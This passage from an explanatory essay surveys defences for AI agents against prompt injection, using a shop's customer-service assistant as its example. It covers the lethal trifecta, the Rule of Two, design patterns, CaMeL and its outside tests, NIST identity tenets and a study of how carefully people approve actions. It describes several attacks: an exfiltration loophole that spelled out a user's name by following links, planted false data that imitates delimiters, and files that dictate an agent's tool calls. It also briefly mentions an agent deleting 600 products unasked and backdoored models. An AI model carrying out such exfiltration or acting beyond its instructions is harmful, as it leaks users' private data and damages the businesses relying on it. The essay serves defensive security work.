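The program must also identify who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult when an email quotes a stranger or an agent has saved a fact to memory without its source.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

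In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. This rule doesn't depend on identifying who wrote the text the agent reads. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

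The trifecta covers only data theft. The courier's employee could still get his £39, because a false refund doesn't require private data to leave the shop. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. An agent may have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

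The shop's assistant has all three, and removing any of them would cost the shop something.

| Property removed | How the shop could do it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Let the assistant read only text by trusted staff | The assistant can't read customers' tickets |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Take away the order, customer and refund tools | It can explain the returns policy but can't find an order or pay a refund |
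| Changes and outside communication | Have staff send every reply and approve every refund | Customers who write at night wait until morning |

Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session if the change blocks the route an attack would take. For example, an agent could browse the web without any private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. This works for research, where the agent can report to its user at the end, but not for the shop, whose assistant has to reply to the person who supplied the untrusted text.

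The stock agent that deleted 600 products had read only the shop's own records, so it satisfied the Rule of Two. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Loopholes in fixed rules

A rule enforced by ordinary code can still have a loophole. Anthropic restricted Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't extract private data by telling the model to put it into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, as Willison reported in July 2026. Ayush Paul, who found the loophole, built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to spell out the user's name by following them. This recorded the name in the server's log, and the same method revealed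 the user's home city and employer.

Anthropic closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. This was a conventional repair, because the flaw was in one rule, and changing it blocked the whole route however the attacker worded the page. Developers can still make mistakes when they move a safeguard out of the model, but they can patch those mistakes as they would in other software.

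OpenAI uses the same approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by Willison, injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. The company's security chief says the setting reduces functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Most users will therefore leave it off and remain exposed to the attacks it is meant to prevent.

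### Six ways to build a restricted agent

A developer can restrict what untrusted text can influence instead of removing a whole property. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

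| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong item from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
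| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before the program touches outside data | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, in which the model interprets the request |

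These restrictions can be weaker than they look. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even when a plan only allows an agent to find and move files, an injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. In the dual LLM pattern, the second model could hide private data in a draft reply as invisible characters.

One of their case studies is a customer service chatbot for a furniture shop, for which they suggest action selection and context minimisation. The chatbot would match each request to a list of approved ones, so it would reject any legitimate request the developers hadn't thought of. They assume its document store contains no product reviews, and suggest making customers log in before the chatbot acts on their orders. Under those conditions, the main threat is the customer's own text. The kitchen shop's assistant also has to read forum posts and courier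 reports, so it needs one of the patterns that process outside text separately.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents that can do less, which means accepting that some tasks are unsuitable for them.

### How CaMeL handles one request

The most developed version of the code-then-execute pattern is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 with labels that follow each piece of data.

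Suppose an employee of the shop tells an agent to refund order 4417 if the courier's report confirms the damage. A planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the report. It writes a short program, which an interpreter made of ordinary code runs line by line.

| Line of the program | What the interpreter does | Sources on the label |
|---|---|---|
| `order = find_order(4417)` | Fetches the order from the shop's database | Shop |
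| `report = get_report(order)` | Fetches the courier's report | Shop, courier |
| `broken = reader("Did it arrive broken?", report)` | Gives the report to a second model, which has no tools and answers yes or no | Shop, courier |
| `if broken: refund(order)` | Checks the shop's refund policy, then pays | – |

Each label records where a value came from and who may read it. When the program combines values, the interpreter combines their labels:

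sources(result) = every source of any input

readers(result) = only the people who may read all the inputs

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developers' policy. A policy for email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the message. This would stop Ben from getting Anna's address, because only Anna and the staff may read it. The policy would block the email even if the planning model had written a program to send it.

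Suppose the courier's hidden text now contains an instruction to refund order 5120. The program has no step that issues this refund, and the second model can't call a tool, so the refund doesn't happen. An instruction to email out the customer database fails for the same reason. As *CaMeLoT* explains, the text can change only the value that the second model returns.

That value can still be false. If the courier's report says an undamaged kettle broke, the second model will probably answer yes, and the shop will refund order 4417. Likewise, an employee who asks for a summary of the courier's reports from this month may get a false account, and a label naming the courier as the source won't show which parts are untrue.

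CaMeL also trusts the planning model and the person making the request. If an employee asks an agent to "make the two lists agree", the planning model could misread the request and write a program that deletes 600 products. The model could also contain a backdoor that responds to a phrase in the request. In either case, the policy check would be the only protection left. When a customer makes the request, the shop needs policies that treat the customer as a possible attacker.

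### Outside tests of CaMeL

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation on AgentDojo recorded only two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded such cases from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The scoring counted the other as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's words.

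*The LLMbda Calculus* then reran CaMeL with and without its policies. CaMeL blocked every attack when the policies were on, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell sharply. Some attacks succeeded without the policies. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that would carry out whichever tool call the file named. This let an attacker who controlled the file choose the agent's tool calls, which separating the two models was meant to prevent.

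Other tests also found low attack success rates. *AutoDojo*, a benchmark from June 2026, reports rates of at most 6.4% for CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT.

CaMeL did much worse against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested three versions of it:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
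| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies and strict tracking | 0% |

Some of these attacks imitated the markers that separate one piece of data from the next, which made the second model extract the wrong value. For example, an attacker might write an email that seems to end halfway and continue as a message from someone else.

The policies alone achieved little, because ordinary tracking follows only the values a program passes along. In the kettle example, the refund call contains an order number from the shop's database, so its label looks clean. But whether the program makes the call depends on the courier's answer. Strict tracking adds the sources of that decision to the call's label, so a policy against refunds influenced by outsiders would stop the false claim, but also every refund based on an honest report. The shop could allow such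 refunds up to £50, but then the false claim would succeed again.

The paper attributes the zero to correct tracking and precise policies, and says that complete policies are much harder to write in practice. A benchmark has a known set of tasks and tools, but the shop adds tools and gets requests that its developers didn't expect.

CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. It took significantly longer than simple filters in tests reported by *ToolFence* (2026), because writing a program takes more tokens than choosing a tool. The planning model also needs the format of a tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that testers had to add this information to the tool descriptions in two benchmarks to get reasonable results, and describes this as a modest, one-time task for each set of tools.

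### Successors and alternatives

Later systems extend CaMeL or use parts of its approach. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts it to several agents by restricting what they send one another, which addresses the kind of handover that spread the attack in Costello's ticket to a second agent. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that a checker can examine a program before it runs. With such a rule, the shop could require an order lookup before every refund.

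*CARI* (2026) lists several alternatives. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also attach labels to data, Progent lets developers write rules for each tool, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security while matching the baseline's task success. If others can reproduce that result outside a benchmark, the large drop in task success with CaMeL's policies may be due more to CaMeL's design than to the general approach.

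Better engineering is less likely to help when an agent follows a document's instructions on whom to pay. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems all had trouble with the same few cases, which it calls the "semantic limit" of defences that track information. If a user has authorised an agent to follow a document, a label can show who wrote it, but not whether the user would accept its instructions.

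### NIST's ten tenets

A policy check depends on knowing which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten principles for establishing this. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. A separate system should decide what the agent may do, whatever the agent tries, and record the agent's actions in a log it can't alter.

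The shop could, for example, give the assistant a new access token for each ticket, valid for ten minutes and only for that customer's orders. NIST's advice on confused deputies combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, which supports the argument that old principles apply.

However, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it has yet to produce the demonstrations and practice guide that will be based on them. The project's concept paper also excluded retrieval, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. Even a perfect identity system could not verify that a passage in the shop's knowledge base is true.

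### How carefully people approve actions

When no fixed rule can separate good actions from bad ones, developers often ask a person to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on how well this works. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

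The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of requests in everyday use. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous ones people miss, but it explains why people might stop reading the requests.

The study has limits. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and they had less to lose from a mistake because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support its own alternative to approval. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working with their own files, they would still miss more than half.

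The alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did. But the classifier is also a model, so auto mode is not a deterministic safeguard. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 unsuccessful injection attempts on Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, not auto mode, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could catch project instructions that tell an agent to run a malicious package that looks ordinary.

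People may be more careful when they review a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. This doesn't prove that users would notice a security problem, since some presumably just want the work done differently, but they do seem to read the plans. The Japanese technology site @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST has pointed to a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and software stops an agent that departs from it. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST also warned that too many approval requests will revive old vulnerabilities.

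Approval therefore makes most sense for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a live database. If the shop's staff had to approve hundreds of £39 refunds a day, they would probably miss most of the false ones. The shop would do better to set a fixed limit on refunds and have staff review only the claims above it.

### Failures prevented, contained and left alone

These safeguards affect each failure differently. The table assumes that the shop has written suitable rules and that the code enforcing them works.

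| Failure | Effect of the safeguards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text adds a refund or an email | Prevented | The program fixes its tool calls before any model reads the text |
| One customer gets another's data | Prevented | Retrieval, account permissions and labels exclude that customer |
| A customer talks the assistant into an undeserved refund | Contained | The refund can only be on the customer's own order, up to the cap |
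| An agent deletes products without being told to | Contained | The agent has limited permissions, and the shop keeps backups |
| A backdoored model requests a harmful action | Contained | Policies still block whatever the agent has no permission to do |
| The assistant behaves differently from run to run | Contained | The same limits apply on every run |
| A planted passage or report produces a false summary | Left alone | The summary may go to the right person through a permitted tool |
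| The model misjudges the evidence | Left alone | The rules restrict the action, not the reasoning behind it |

A failure can move up the table if the shop gives up a feature. Staff could prevent unprompted deletions completely by taking away the agent's permission to delete, but someone would then have to remove discontinued products by hand. The shop could also prevent some false answers by restricting the assistant to prewritten replies, but it would then have little reason to use a language model.

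The argument that existing principles suffice is therefore strongest for actions that developers can specify in advance. The shop can write down who may receive a customer's address, and ordinary code will enforce that rule however an attacker words a request. The argument is weaker when the right action depends on what a text means, such as whether a damage report is credible. Applying the principles properly would then require a rule that distinguishes honest reports from false ones, and the shop needs a model to read the reports because it can't write that rule.

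The argument fails when the answer itself causes the harm. Suppose the assistant reads the correct returns policy but tells a customer that she has 60 days to return an item instead of 30. She asked the question, she is allowed to see the policy, and the reply goes to her own address, so the shop's access rules don't block it.
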